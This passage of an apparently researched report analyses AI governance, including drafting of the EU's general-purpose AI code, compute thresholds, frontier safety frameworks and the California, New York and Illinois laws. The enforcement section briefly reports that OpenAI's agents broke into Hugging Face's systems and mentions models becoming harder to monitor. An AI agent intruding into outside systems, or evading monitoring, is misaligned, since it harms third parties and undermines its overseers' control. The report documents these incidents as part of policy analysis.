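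In April 2026, Anjinho (2026) asked to meet Commission officials to discuss whether the Commission has legal means to demand more transparency during drafting, and how it would handle public requests for documents about the process. Her letter cited a 2024 judgment in which the EU's Court of Justice found an overriding public interest in access to several harmonised standards, because they form part of EU law.

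Like the judgment, a related part of the Commission's October proposal concerns finished standards. Eversheds Sutherland's *Commercially Connected Shorts* (2026) reports that the proposal would make certain standards referenced in EU laws free to read. Free access would help a small company that has to comply and a worker who wants to know what an employer promised, but it would not help either of them influence the wording.

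On 27 November 2026, the European Ombudsman, Anjinho, announced that she had asked the Commission to make the standards organisations' drafting process more transparent (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). An Ombudsman's request isn't legally binding, and this one came too late for EN 18286, which had taken legal effect six weeks earlier. It could still affect the standards that JTC 21 has not finished, including the one on risk management.

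## The European code of practice for general-purpose AI models

Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice between September 2024 and July 2025, taking comments from about a thousand participants. The participants never voted on its wording, whereas national bodies vote on the standards that JTC 21 writes. Each AI company then decided whether to sign the Code.

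The code details duties that the AI Act describes only in general terms. Every provider of a general-purpose model must document it and have a policy for complying with EU copyright law. Providers of the most advanced models, which the Act identifies mainly by training compute, must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning risks of large-scale harm.

### Thirteen authors and a thousand participants

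The European Commission's AI Office, which supervises general-purpose AI models, chose the chairs and vice-chairs from independent experts who had expressed interest. Those chosen included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament. According to the Commission's page *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September 2024. The four working groups covered transparency and copyright, risk assessment, technical safeguards, and governance within companies.

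Participants could submit comments during meetings or in writing within two weeks, and the chairs decided what to do with them. Providers also had their own workshops with the chairs, starting on 23 October. The chairs produced drafts in November and December 2024 and in March 2025, and the Commission published the final text on 10 July 2025. That was about two months late, but the process took just over nine months, compared with more than three years for EN 18286.

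Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, another campaign group, interviewed insiders about these meetings. According to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, participants submitted questions beforehand through an app and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. During the meetings, participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. The organisers did not give the European Writers Council the full list of participants it requested, so its secretary general wrote down names from the screen and looked them up later to find possible allies.

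### Outside evaluation

The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) would have committed providers of the most advanced models to "sufficient independent expert testing" before release. The AI Office or another outside evaluator could do the testing. The chairs did not define "sufficient". They asked participants when such testing would be unnecessary, and who could do it while the evaluation industry was still immature.

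According to *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, an online encyclopaedia article, the final code requires providers to have independent external evaluators test their models. A provider is exempt if it shows that its model is "similarly safe" to one that already complies with the code, or if it can't find a qualified evaluator.

A non-profit representative told Corporate Europe Observatory that technology companies had resisted outside evaluation, though much less than they had resisted the copyright rules. The group's investigation doesn't link either exemption to a particular company. The first exemption may have come from the chairs. Their opening draft already called for less extensive measures when a new model's capabilities matched those of models in safe use.

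The final requirement is in some ways firmer than the original, because a provider that skips outside testing must now fit one of the exemptions. But the second exemption could be easy to abuse. Qualified evaluators may turn down a provider that offers little time or poor access, and the provider could then claim that none was available. The risk of abuse depends largely on how hard the AI Office expects providers to look for evaluators.

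### Which risks every provider must assess

The first draft listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI models; automated AI research; large-scale persuasion and manipulation; and large-scale illegal discrimination. Providers could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance.

The second draft separated the risks that every provider had to assess from a weaker category of additional risks to consider. Companies could now ask the chairs to move a risk to the weaker category instead of deleting it. Google and Microsoft both asked for discrimination to be moved, using identical wording, in lobbying papers that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained. The third draft made this change, requiring providers to consider discrimination only if they could reasonably foresee it and it was specific to the model's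 most advanced capabilities.

The lobbying papers are stronger evidence than the anonymous interviews, because they show what the companies requested before the text changed. They don't prove that the request caused the change, since the chairs may have had their own reasons. The identical wording suggests that two competitors coordinated, or at least copied from the same source.

Civil society groups objected that the third draft left too much of this work to the companies that build products on top of general-purpose models. The model by Laufer and colleagues gives this concern some support, since it shows that a safety rule covering only those companies can lead the original developer to do less on safety. ANSA's *Draft code on AI models biased in favor of Big Tech* (2025) reports that members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the AI Act, including Brando Benifei, wrote to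 Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, to express "grave concern" that the drafts were weakening the law.

When enforcement began in August 2026, the Commission summarised the large-scale risks that the most advanced providers must address. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists them as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. The summary doesn't mention automated AI research or explicitly name discrimination, though discrimination could count as a threat to fundamental rights.

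### Copyright

Business Europe, an employers' federation, called copyright the "make or break" chapter. Developers train general-purpose models on enormous numbers of texts and images, many of them copyrighted. EU law lets companies copy such works for data mining unless the owners have reserved their rights.

Under the first draft, a provider would have checked the copyright status of any dataset before signing a contract to use it. Its web crawlers would have followed robots.txt, a file that sets out what crawlers may collect from a website. It would also have taken reasonable measures to avoid pirate sites, published information about how it respected copyright owners' reservations of rights, and given the AI Office details of its data sources on request.

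Google and Microsoft argued that the early drafts reversed the burden of proof, because a company would have to show that it had complied, instead of a copyright owner having to show that it hadn't. The third draft met much of this objection. It replaced the check on outside datasets with "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and a ban on uses that infringe copyright with reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output. It also weakened the commitment to publish information about owners' reservations of rights.

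The European Writers Council, which represents authors, asked for a list of every copyrighted title in the training data. Without that list, a novelist can't easily find out whether a company copied her book, so a right to complain is of limited use to her.

Some changes favoured copyright owners over the companies. The first draft only encouraged providers to have a contact point for copyright owners and to handle their complaints, but the law firm UGGC Avocats (2025) lists both among the final text's main measures. According to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, providers' crawlers must also avoid websites known for publishing works without permission, and the EU will maintain a list of these sites. But because this rule is about crawling, it may not cover a company that downloads a ready-made collection of pirated books. Open Future, a non-governmental organisation, had raised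 this problem with the third draft.

### What a signature is worth

A provider that signs and follows the code can use it to show compliance with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Commission will then focus on checking whether the provider follows the code. A provider can sign only some chapters, but it loses this advantage for the chapters it leaves out.

A provider that doesn't sign has the same legal duties and must show in another way that it meets them. Nemitz, a former Commission official, and Oueslati, a researcher at the think tank The Future Society, point out in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (2025) that such a provider must demonstrate that its own methods work as well as the code's. UGGC Avocats says the Commission has promised stricter checks for companies that don't sign.

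These advantages limit how demanding the code can be. Suppose a provider would spend €5 million proving compliance independently, but only €1 million on paperwork as a signatory. Signing saves it €4 million, so it gains overall if the code's other requirements cost less than €4 million more than its own methods. If a draft's requirements would cost €6 million more, it will refuse to sign. To get its signature, the chairs must weaken the text, or the Commission must make proving compliance independently more expensive.

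Only the provider knows the most it would accept, so it has a reason to understate that limit. In February 2025, five months before the final text, Meta's chief lobbyist said the company would not sign unless the code changed significantly, and Google cast doubt on its own participation. These threats carried weight because, as Nemitz and Oueslati argue, some in the EU had come to measure the code's success by whether large American companies signed. Consumer groups and authors could not make a similar threat, because the code didn't need their signatures.

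### Who signed

Meta confirmed on 18 July 2025 that it would not sign the code. Two weeks later the Commission announced the first 26 signatories, including Amazon, Google, IBM and Microsoft (Kroet, 2025). The list has since changed. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 companies that signed the whole code, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and the French developer Mistral AI. Neither DeepSeek nor Alibaba, two of the main Chinese developers, is on the list.

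Elon Musk's company xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it must find another way to show that it meets its duties on transparency and copyright. Dividing the code into chapters let the Commission get a partial signature from a company that disagreed over one subject, but it also let a company avoid the parts it liked least.

Google signed despite its earlier doubts. Its threat may have been a bluff, or the changes in the third and final drafts may have satisfied it. Meta's refusal is equally hard to interpret. It had called the second draft "regulatory overreach", but Nemitz and Oueslati think American companies also used refusal to show support for their own government, which opposed European rules on technology.

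### Too close to the companies, or too hard on them

Civil society groups complained mainly that providers had privileged access to the chairs. Nearly half of the companies reportedly invited to the provider workshops, fifteen in all, were American. Corporate Europe Observatory's sources said that other participants never received the promised minutes. Civil society groups got a workshop only after the third draft, and one participant said the organisers told them then that only minor changes were still possible. According to Nemitz and Oueslati, a few leading American companies also met bilaterally with the Commission near the end and saw the latest text when others could not.

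In its description of the process, the Commission justified the workshops by saying that providers were the code's "main addressees". That is a good reason to ask providers whether a test is practical or what it costs, but a weaker reason to show a late draft only to them, since others could then neither answer their objections nor notice what had been removed. A member of the think tank Pour Demain saw the arrangement as a possible compromise, because the Act did not require the AI Office to include civil society at all. Google complained that other participants heavily outnumbered the model developers, which was true but mattered less because nobody voted.

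There was also a dispute over the consultants who helped the AI Office organise the process. Insiders said the consultants reviewed or summarised written comments before the drafters saw them. The lead firm, Wavestone, had business ties with Microsoft, Google and Amazon. A professor of public management told the investigators that such ties aren't automatically a conflict of interest but could be a political problem. Table.Media's *GPAI Code of Conduct* (2025) reported that the two campaign groups took the matter to the European Ombudsman in June 2025.

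Microsoft and Google made the opposite complaint, that the drafts went "beyond the scope of the AI Act". The American government's mission to the EU called the code excessively burdensome and pressed the Commission to pause the Act. The code is voluntary, and according to its text, as quoted by the law firm Paul, Weiss, it helps providers meet existing obligations "without creating new ones".

This reply is legally correct but incomplete in practice. Saying that the code adds no duties doesn't prove that each of its measures follows from the Act. The code can also influence companies that refuse to sign it. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* concludes from the Office's letters that it expects providers either to sign or to comply with the three chapters in another way. If that is right, the code has become the standard for all providers,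 including those that haven't signed. Nemitz and Oueslati expect American courts to use it similarly, by treating a company that ignores it as careless. That would be the effect McAdams described, in which an announcement that carries no penalty of its own changes what people expect.

### Were the chairs neutral deadlock-breakers?

The chairs resembled the neutral member in Farrell and Simcoe's model. None of them represented a provider or a copyright owner, and they could settle a dispute without anyone's consent. They produced a text in under a year on subjects where authors and AI companies might otherwise have held out indefinitely.

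They were also better placed than that member, who has to choose at random, because they had the expertise to judge the arguments and combine proposals. They wrote every draft, so everyone else had to argue from their text.

But the chairs, unlike the neutral member, did not make the final decision. The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, had to find the code adequate, and then companies had to sign it. The Commission wanted companies to sign, but it also wanted good relations with Washington. In February 2025 the Trump administration had threatened tariffs against governments that fined or taxed American technology companies, linking separate issues in the way Krasner described. A chair with no personal interest in the result could still conclude that a stricter text would fail.

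The drafts fit this explanation. On discrimination and copyright, the third draft moved towards what large providers had requested, and the code needed those providers' signatures. IAPP reports that both sides complained about the result, but each would probably have complained about almost any text, so the complaints don't prove that the chairs settled midway between them.

The Commission could have protected the chairs better. As Nemitz and Oueslati pointed out, it had the power to give the code general validity in the EU even if no company signed. A credible promise to use this power would have made companies' threats not to sign much weaker. The fixed start date for providers' duties, 2 August 2025, did help, because without a code, companies would have had to work out alone how to comply.

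### The code on marking AI-generated content

The EU later used the same approach for labelling and marking AI-generated content. From 2 August 2026, companies must tell users when they are dealing with a chatbot, label deepfakes, and mark AI-generated content so that software can detect it. A voluntary code describes how to meet the labelling and marking requirements. As with the first code, the duties apply whether or not a company signs. Companies that ignore them risk fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

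The Commission's first list of signatories to the labelling code had more than 180 organisations, compared with 26 for the general-purpose code. The difference doesn't show that the second negotiation went better, because far more organisations use AI to generate content than build general-purpose models, and labelling a video probably costs much less than assessing whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Marks also have some of the advantages of a compatibility standard, because detection software works better when many companies mark their content in the same way.

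### Enforcement in 2026

Providers' duties under the Act began in August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. It can now demand documents, test models, order changes and impose fines. Two days before enforcement began, Daws (2026) reported in *OpenAI aligns safety practices with EU AI Act's GPAI Code* that OpenAI had set out how its practices matched the code.

The Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, describes the Office's earlier approach as very cooperative. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties. The Commission also opened channels for whistleblowers, other complainants and companies that build on general-purpose models to report suspected violations (The Brussels Times, 2026).

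Parts of the code still need interpretation, apparently because agreement on the final text left open what some of its words required. Signatories have a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the code consistently. In October 2026 the European Commission published *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, a study of one commitment, on who inside a company is responsible for managing systemic risk. The study concentrates on the measure that divides these responsibilities into four kinds, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and offers providers a checklist.

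Safety incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed the whole code, were a harder test. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. By November, the Commission had asked both companies for more information about their recent incidents. According to Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, the Commission asked how many there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor.

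The incidents show that signing the code doesn't guarantee safe development, but not whether the code helped, because nobody knows what these companies would have done without it. They also make it more important to check what signatories report. In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups warned that the most demanding obligations depend on providers' own declarations. They called for the EU to build the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results, and to follow its questions with evaluations, fines or removal from the market where necessary.

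## How compute thresholds and safety frameworks spread across companies and laws

The AI Act identifies the most advanced models by a simple measure, the amount of arithmetic used to train them, which allows the AI Office to put extra safety questions to their providers. The arithmetic is counted in floating-point operations (FLOP), single steps such as adding or multiplying two numbers. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, which is a 1 followed by 25 zeros. California, New York and Illinois set their thresholds at 10^26 FLOP, ten times as high.

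The three states also require large developers to publish a frontier safety framework, a document that describes which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do when a model reaches them. Governments came up with the compute thresholds and companies with the frameworks, but both spread largely because others copied them.

### A number that outlived its order

The American compute threshold was introduced in President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which required developers to tell the federal government about any model trained with "a quantity of computing power greater than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations". The order gave no reason for the figure, which was to apply only until the Commerce Department set its own criteria. *Data-Centric AI Governance* (2024) calls the figure arbitrary.

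California's legislature then used the 10^26 FLOP threshold in SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener. According to Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047*, the bill combined this threshold with a cost of at least $100 million. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024, objecting in his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024) that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, when smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous.

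Exactly a year later, Newsom signed the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), which sets the same 10^26 threshold as Biden's order, in the same words. SB 1047 would have required developers to put safeguards in place against catastrophic harm, while SB 53 mostly requires them to publish documents and report incidents. The legislature acknowledged Newsom's earlier point in a finding that smaller or less advanced models may also become dangerous and need further laws. He accepted the threshold this time, which suggests that he cared more about the duties attached to it than about the number.

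New York's legislature had already passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, also with a 10^26 threshold. By then President Trump had rescinded the executive order, Newsom had vetoed SB 1047, and SB 53 was not yet law. Nobody could punish New York for choosing a different number, so power is a poor explanation for why it chose the same one.

Shared drafters explain part of the sequence. Wiener wrote both Californian bills. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an analysis of SB 53, lists the advocacy groups Economic Security California Action and Encode among the bill's sponsors, and both had sponsored SB 1047. But Wiener didn't write Biden's order or New York's bill. A focal point explains those steps better, because everyone working on such rules already knew the number 10^26, though some of the same experts may have advised several governments.

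The 10^26 FLOP threshold also served different purposes. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) notes that a federal framework meant to preserve the technological lead of the United States and its allies singled out models above that threshold. The best threshold for protecting that lead would match the best one for preventing accidents only by coincidence.

### Why nobody chose 4 × 10^25

Proposals for international treaties also use round numbers. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals, four of which specify thresholds. The limits on total training compute in those four range from 10^22 to 10^27 FLOP, and all are whole powers of ten.

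Schelling's argument about round numbers predicts this pattern, because negotiators would haggle over a figure such as 4 × 10^25. But rounding also makes sense when nobody knows within a factor of ten where danger begins, so the pattern could reflect technical judgement.

A preference for round numbers also leaves several candidates. Each of the four proposals would prohibit training above a certain amount of compute. One sets this limit at 10^24, one at 10^25 and two at 10^27, so the strictest limit is a thousandth of the loosest. The two loosest proposals would also license or monitor training above 10^25, the number the EU uses. A convention about round numbers can narrow the choice, but settling on one number also requires an earlier rule or a shared aim.

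### Which models a factor of ten covers

The European Commission said the 10^25 threshold would capture the most advanced models of the time, namely OpenAI's GPT-4 and probably Google's Gemini. The table applies both thresholds to estimates that *Data-Centric AI Governance* collected from other researchers.

| Model | Estimated training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25? | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|---|
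| Claude 2 | 3.9 × 10^24 | No | No |
| Llama 3 70B | 6.3 × 10^24 | No | No |
| GPT-4 | 2.2 × 10^25 | Yes | No |
| Gemini 1.5 | 5.0 × 10^25 | Yes | No |

The European threshold covers two of these models and the American one covers none. GPT-4 would have needed about four and a half times as much training compute to reach 10^26. The choice of threshold therefore determined whether regulation would cover models already in use or only their successors.

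*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the same choice relative to the frontier, the most advanced models available. It places 10^25 at the frontier, where models may already have dangerous capabilities, and 10^26 above it, where new capabilities are hard to predict. A threshold of 10^24, below the frontier, would be the most cautious but might burden developers unnecessarily.

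As training runs grow, a larger share of the models that exceed the lower threshold also exceed the higher one. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* estimates that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two exceeded 10^26. Its median forecasts for the end of 2028 are 165 models above the lower threshold (90 per cent range 103 to 306) and 81 above the higher one (45 to 148). The lower threshold would then cover about twice as many models as the higher one, compared with 15 times as many in 2025.

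If the largest training runs grow fourfold each year, they take about 20 months to grow tenfold. For a frontier developer, the American threshold therefore works much like the European one with a 20-month delay. A smaller developer whose training runs grow more slowly could go many more years without these duties.

### Why Europe and America kept different numbers

A developer can obey both thresholds at once, whereas a driver can't keep to both the left and the right. If its model took 3 × 10^26 FLOP, the developer must follow the rules in Europe and in the three states. If the model took 3 × 10^25, it has these duties only in Europe. In Farrell and Simcoe's terms, C is hardly larger than B, so neither side has much reason to give up its own number.

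Governments could still change the thresholds. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) notes that the European Commission can update the EU's threshold through a delegated act, without passing a new law through the European Parliament. In California, the Department of Technology must recommend by 1 January 2027, and every year after that, whether to update the definitions in SB 53. It must consider similar thresholds elsewhere and align with any federal definition as far as the law's purposes allow. A new federal threshold could therefore lead California to change its own, while a European one would carry less weight.

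### A convenient measure that is getting worse

Compute thresholds are popular partly because the alternatives are harder to apply. A developer can estimate compute before training starts, but it can test a model's capabilities only once the model exists. SB 53 lists the qualities California wants in a definition: it should be simple, developers should know early whether it covers them, and outsiders should be able to check it. A compute threshold is simple and lets developers know early, but it is harder for outsiders to check because most commercial developers don't disclose how much compute they used.

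Lawmakers have therefore combined compute with other measures. The first version of New York's law included a training cost threshold of $100 million. California imposes its full set of duties only on developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. A start-up that has $300 million in revenue and trains a model with 2 × 10^26 FLOP must publish a short transparency report and report serious incidents, but it doesn't need a safety framework. This reduces paperwork for smaller companies, although their models could be just as dangerous.

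The AI Act uses compute as a starting presumption for whether a model poses systemic risk. The Commission can also classify a model as posing systemic risk after considering its test results and number of users. The Act presumes that a model has a high impact on the European market if at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends using compute mainly as an initial filter to decide which models need closer study. Better data, more efficient training and new designs let developers build more capable models with the same compute. Suppose these improvements halve the compute needed for a given capability every year. If a model took 2 × 10^26 FLOP to train in 2025, an equally capable one would take 5 × 10^25 in 2027, which is below the American threshold, and about 6 × 10^24 in 2030, which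 is below the European one too.

Whether a model crosses a threshold also depends on which compute regulators count. California's definition includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, two kinds of further training that follow the main run. A model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP of initial training and 2 × 10^25 FLOP of reinforcement learning is therefore over the threshold. The definition excludes the compute a model uses to answer questions after release, even though some models give better answers when they use more of it.

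Another gap is distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a large one. The small model may inherit many of the large one's abilities at a fraction of the compute. The first version of New York's law covered distilled models that took more than $5 million of compute, but the final version left them out. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes adding the large model's training compute to the small model's total. A small model that took 10^24 FLOP and learned from one that took 2 × 10^26 would then count as slightly over 2 × 10^26. This would bring many small models under the rules, including some with modest abilities.

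### From one company's policy to sixteen promises

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy ranked models by AI Safety Levels, which, like biosafety levels, each had their own safeguards. Under the policy, Anthropic would pause if a model reached a level before the safeguards for it were ready. OpenAI published a similar document three months later, and Google DeepMind published one in May 2024.

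Later that month, governments turned the idea into a general promise at a summit in Seoul. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reports that 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. They promised to assess their models' risks throughout development, set thresholds for unacceptable risk, and explain how they would stay within them. They also promised not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

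The summit made Anthropic's format the obvious choice for companies that had no framework yet. They could copy a structure that the public and several governments already understood, while keeping control of the contents. Governments could not punish a company for refusing to sign, so this was closer to a focal point than to coercion, though a company that sold to a government may have felt some pressure.

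Ministers from 27 countries and the EU also promised to agree on shared risk thresholds, which would have defined what counts as too dangerous instead of leaving each company to decide. California's SB 53, passed sixteen months later, still left that decision to the companies.

### Common headings, different limits

SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's framework must cover, including the developer's thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside evaluators, the security of its unreleased models, and the risks of using models inside the company. The legislature found that the major developers had already made frameworks an industry practice, but not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes the law as an attempt to turn voluntary commitments into enforceable ones.

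The risks covered by these rules have also converged. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The EU code covers the same broad dangers but adds manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. Its signatories must also write a framework, so a company can reuse much of the same document in California and the EU.

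Companies still differ over whether to include some risks in their frameworks. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion as a separate category in the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework. Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its own framework five months later.

Developers also set their own limits, because SB 53 requires them to describe the thresholds they use but doesn't set those thresholds. Suppose volunteers without a model's help complete a dangerous laboratory task 5 per cent of the time. One developer might add safeguards if its model raises this to 10 per cent, while another waits until it reaches 40 per cent. Both would comply with the law if they published and followed these rules, although the second developer's model could help many more people complete the task before the developer had to act.

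The game theory described earlier suggests why the format converged but the limits did not. Common headings save everyone work and require almost nothing of a developer. A common limit could delay one developer's model and not another's, so each developer has a reason to prefer its own limit. If stopping means losing customers to a rival that carries on, developers with a shared duty to stop face a prisoner's dilemma.

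### How Anthropic withdrew its promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic rewrote its policy and dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI had similarly said in April 2025 that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

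Anthropic's reasoning makes sense for one company, since pausing alone lets rivals that may be less careful get ahead. But if two evenly matched developers both adopt a rule that requires pausing only with a significant lead, neither has to pause. A pledge with an entry-into-force threshold, which takes effect only once enough developers join, would also protect a company from stopping alone, but would still require members to stop once it took effect.

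Anthropic was also one of the 16 companies that promised at Seoul not to develop or deploy a system with unmanageable risks. The promise had no exception for competition, but nobody could enforce it. SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires companies to follow their frameworks, with fines of up to $1 million per violation. But it lets them change a framework if they publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, so a company can avoid a fine by withdrawing a promise before breaking it.

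This gives developers some reason to promise less, because anything they write down can later count against them. Nothing in the reported reason for Anthropic's change suggests that the law prompted it. The $1 million fine is also small, at less than a day's revenue even for a developer that only just meets the revenue test.

### How New York came to copy California

New York's first RAISE Act went further than California's law. Its June 2025 text, reproduced in AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The maximum fine was $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones.

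Governor Kathy Hochul had until the end of 2025 to decide on New York's RAISE Act. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) says she reportedly threatened to replace the bill's whole text with California's law or to veto it. She and the bill's sponsor, Assemblymember Alex Bores, then reached a compromise. She signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 on the understanding that legislators would amend it, and signed the amended version on 27 March 2026.

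The amendment, which the New York State Senate (2026) published as bill S8828, replaced the first version's main article. It repeats California's definitions almost word for word and lists the same ten framework topics in the same order. Some of the opening findings also match, including one on AI's potential for "wildfire forecasting and prevention". Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' requirements for frameworks and transparency reports as identical.

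The table shows what changed and adds the Illinois law of July 2026, which used the same model.

| | New York, June 2025 | California | New York, amended | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Above 10^26 FLOP and $100 million in compute, plus some distilled models | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP |
| Large developers | Over $100 million spent on training compute | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $500 million in revenue |
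| Ban on unsafe release | Yes | No | No | No |
| Deadline for most incident reports | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine: first violation, later ones | $10 million, $30 million | $1 million, $1 million | $1 million, $3 million | $1 million, $3 million |
| Annual independent audit | No | No | No | From 2028 |

New York kept its 72-hour deadline and higher fines for repeat violations. It also added an office in its Department of Financial Services, and large developers must register with that office and help fund it. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out that the office can make further rules, including new reporting requirements, so the two laws may diverge again. California protects whistleblowers at AI developers, while the RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

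An amendment removed the audit requirement from New York's bill before legislators passed it in June 2025, as MultiState confirms. Some accounts, including Cooley's, wrongly attribute the removal to the governor's later amendments. Industry pressure may have played a part in the removal.

Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, reports that the changes followed pressure from the technology industry. Hochul explained the changes by saying that the first bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her veto and the companies' lobbying are good explanations for why the law became weaker.

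Power explains less well why New York's law came to resemble California's. Companies would have welcomed many weaker texts, and Governor Hochul's lawyers could have written a new one. California's law stood out because it had already survived a round of lobbying and would apply to the same developers from 1 January, less than two weeks after Hochul signed New York's. Matching it also saved those developers from preparing two different frameworks. Power decided roughly how strict New York's law would be, while California's law served as the focal point and supplied most of the wording. Technical merit probably mattered least, because nobody had yet seen how California's law worked in practice.

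### Illinois adds an auditor

Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Dougherty (2026) reports that lawmakers estimated the three states together make up roughly 40 per cent of the American AI market. A developer would lose a lot by avoiding all three. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) concludes that the states' shared rules have in effect become a national standard.

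The main addition in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, in the version the state Senate passed, is an annual audit of every large developer. The audits start on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies as large, whichever is later. The auditor must have access to experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on what it finds. The auditor can see unredacted documents, though the developer may require it to read them on the premises.

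The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the law, describe any material departures and assess the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026).

These audits could catch a developer that cheats, but they mainly check whether it follows its own framework. In the earlier example, an auditor could confirm that Birch does nothing until its model raises the success rate to 40 per cent, and Birch would pass. The law doesn't require the auditor to decide whether 40 per cent is too high.

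NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Show Your Work* (2026) reports fierce opposition from technology lobbyists, which Anthropic and OpenAI did not join. A developer that already pays for outside evaluations may be happy for its rivals to have to do the same. The split made it harder for opponents to claim that no leading developer could accept the audits. The rest of the bill closely followed the other two states' laws, so the audits also stood out as the main thing to argue about.

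Lawmakers have also looked for ways to recognise rules from elsewhere. Another bill in the Illinois General Assembly would let a developer meet some of the bill's requirements by agreeing to follow the EU code's safety and security rules, a provision that fits Farrell and Simcoe's definition of a converter.

All three states can accept compliance with a federal incident reporting rule that is at least as strict as their own, but Illinois also requires the federal rule to include independent audits at least as strict as its own. If Congress copied California's text, developers would still need an auditor for Illinois, unless Congress also overrode the state laws, as the White House has urged.

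## Voluntary agreements between AI companies and governments

While American states were writing laws, the White House and several other governments were negotiating directly with the leaders of AI companies. Leaders can agree on a text quickly because they don't have to circulate drafts to national bodies or wait for a ballot, but they tend to save time by leaving the details for later. Besides the Seoul commitments of 2024, the main results are the White House commitments of July 2023, the White House Accord of 29 September 2026 and the Paris Call of 9 November 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed all of them.

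### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden appeared with the leaders of seven American companies to announce voluntary commitments on AI (White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). The companies were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The Verge's *More companies commit to the White House AI safety accord* lists eight more that joined in September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple became the sixteenth in July 2024.

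The companies promised to have their own staff and outsiders test AI systems before release. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and each other, protect the weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) of unreleased models, and let outsiders report weaknesses. Finally, they agreed to develop ways to mark AI-generated content, publicly describe their systems' capabilities and limits, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

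The commitments did not specify how much testing was enough, which outsiders should do it, or what result should stop a release. They assigned no agency to check compliance, and The Verge pointed out that companies would face no punishment for failing to follow through.

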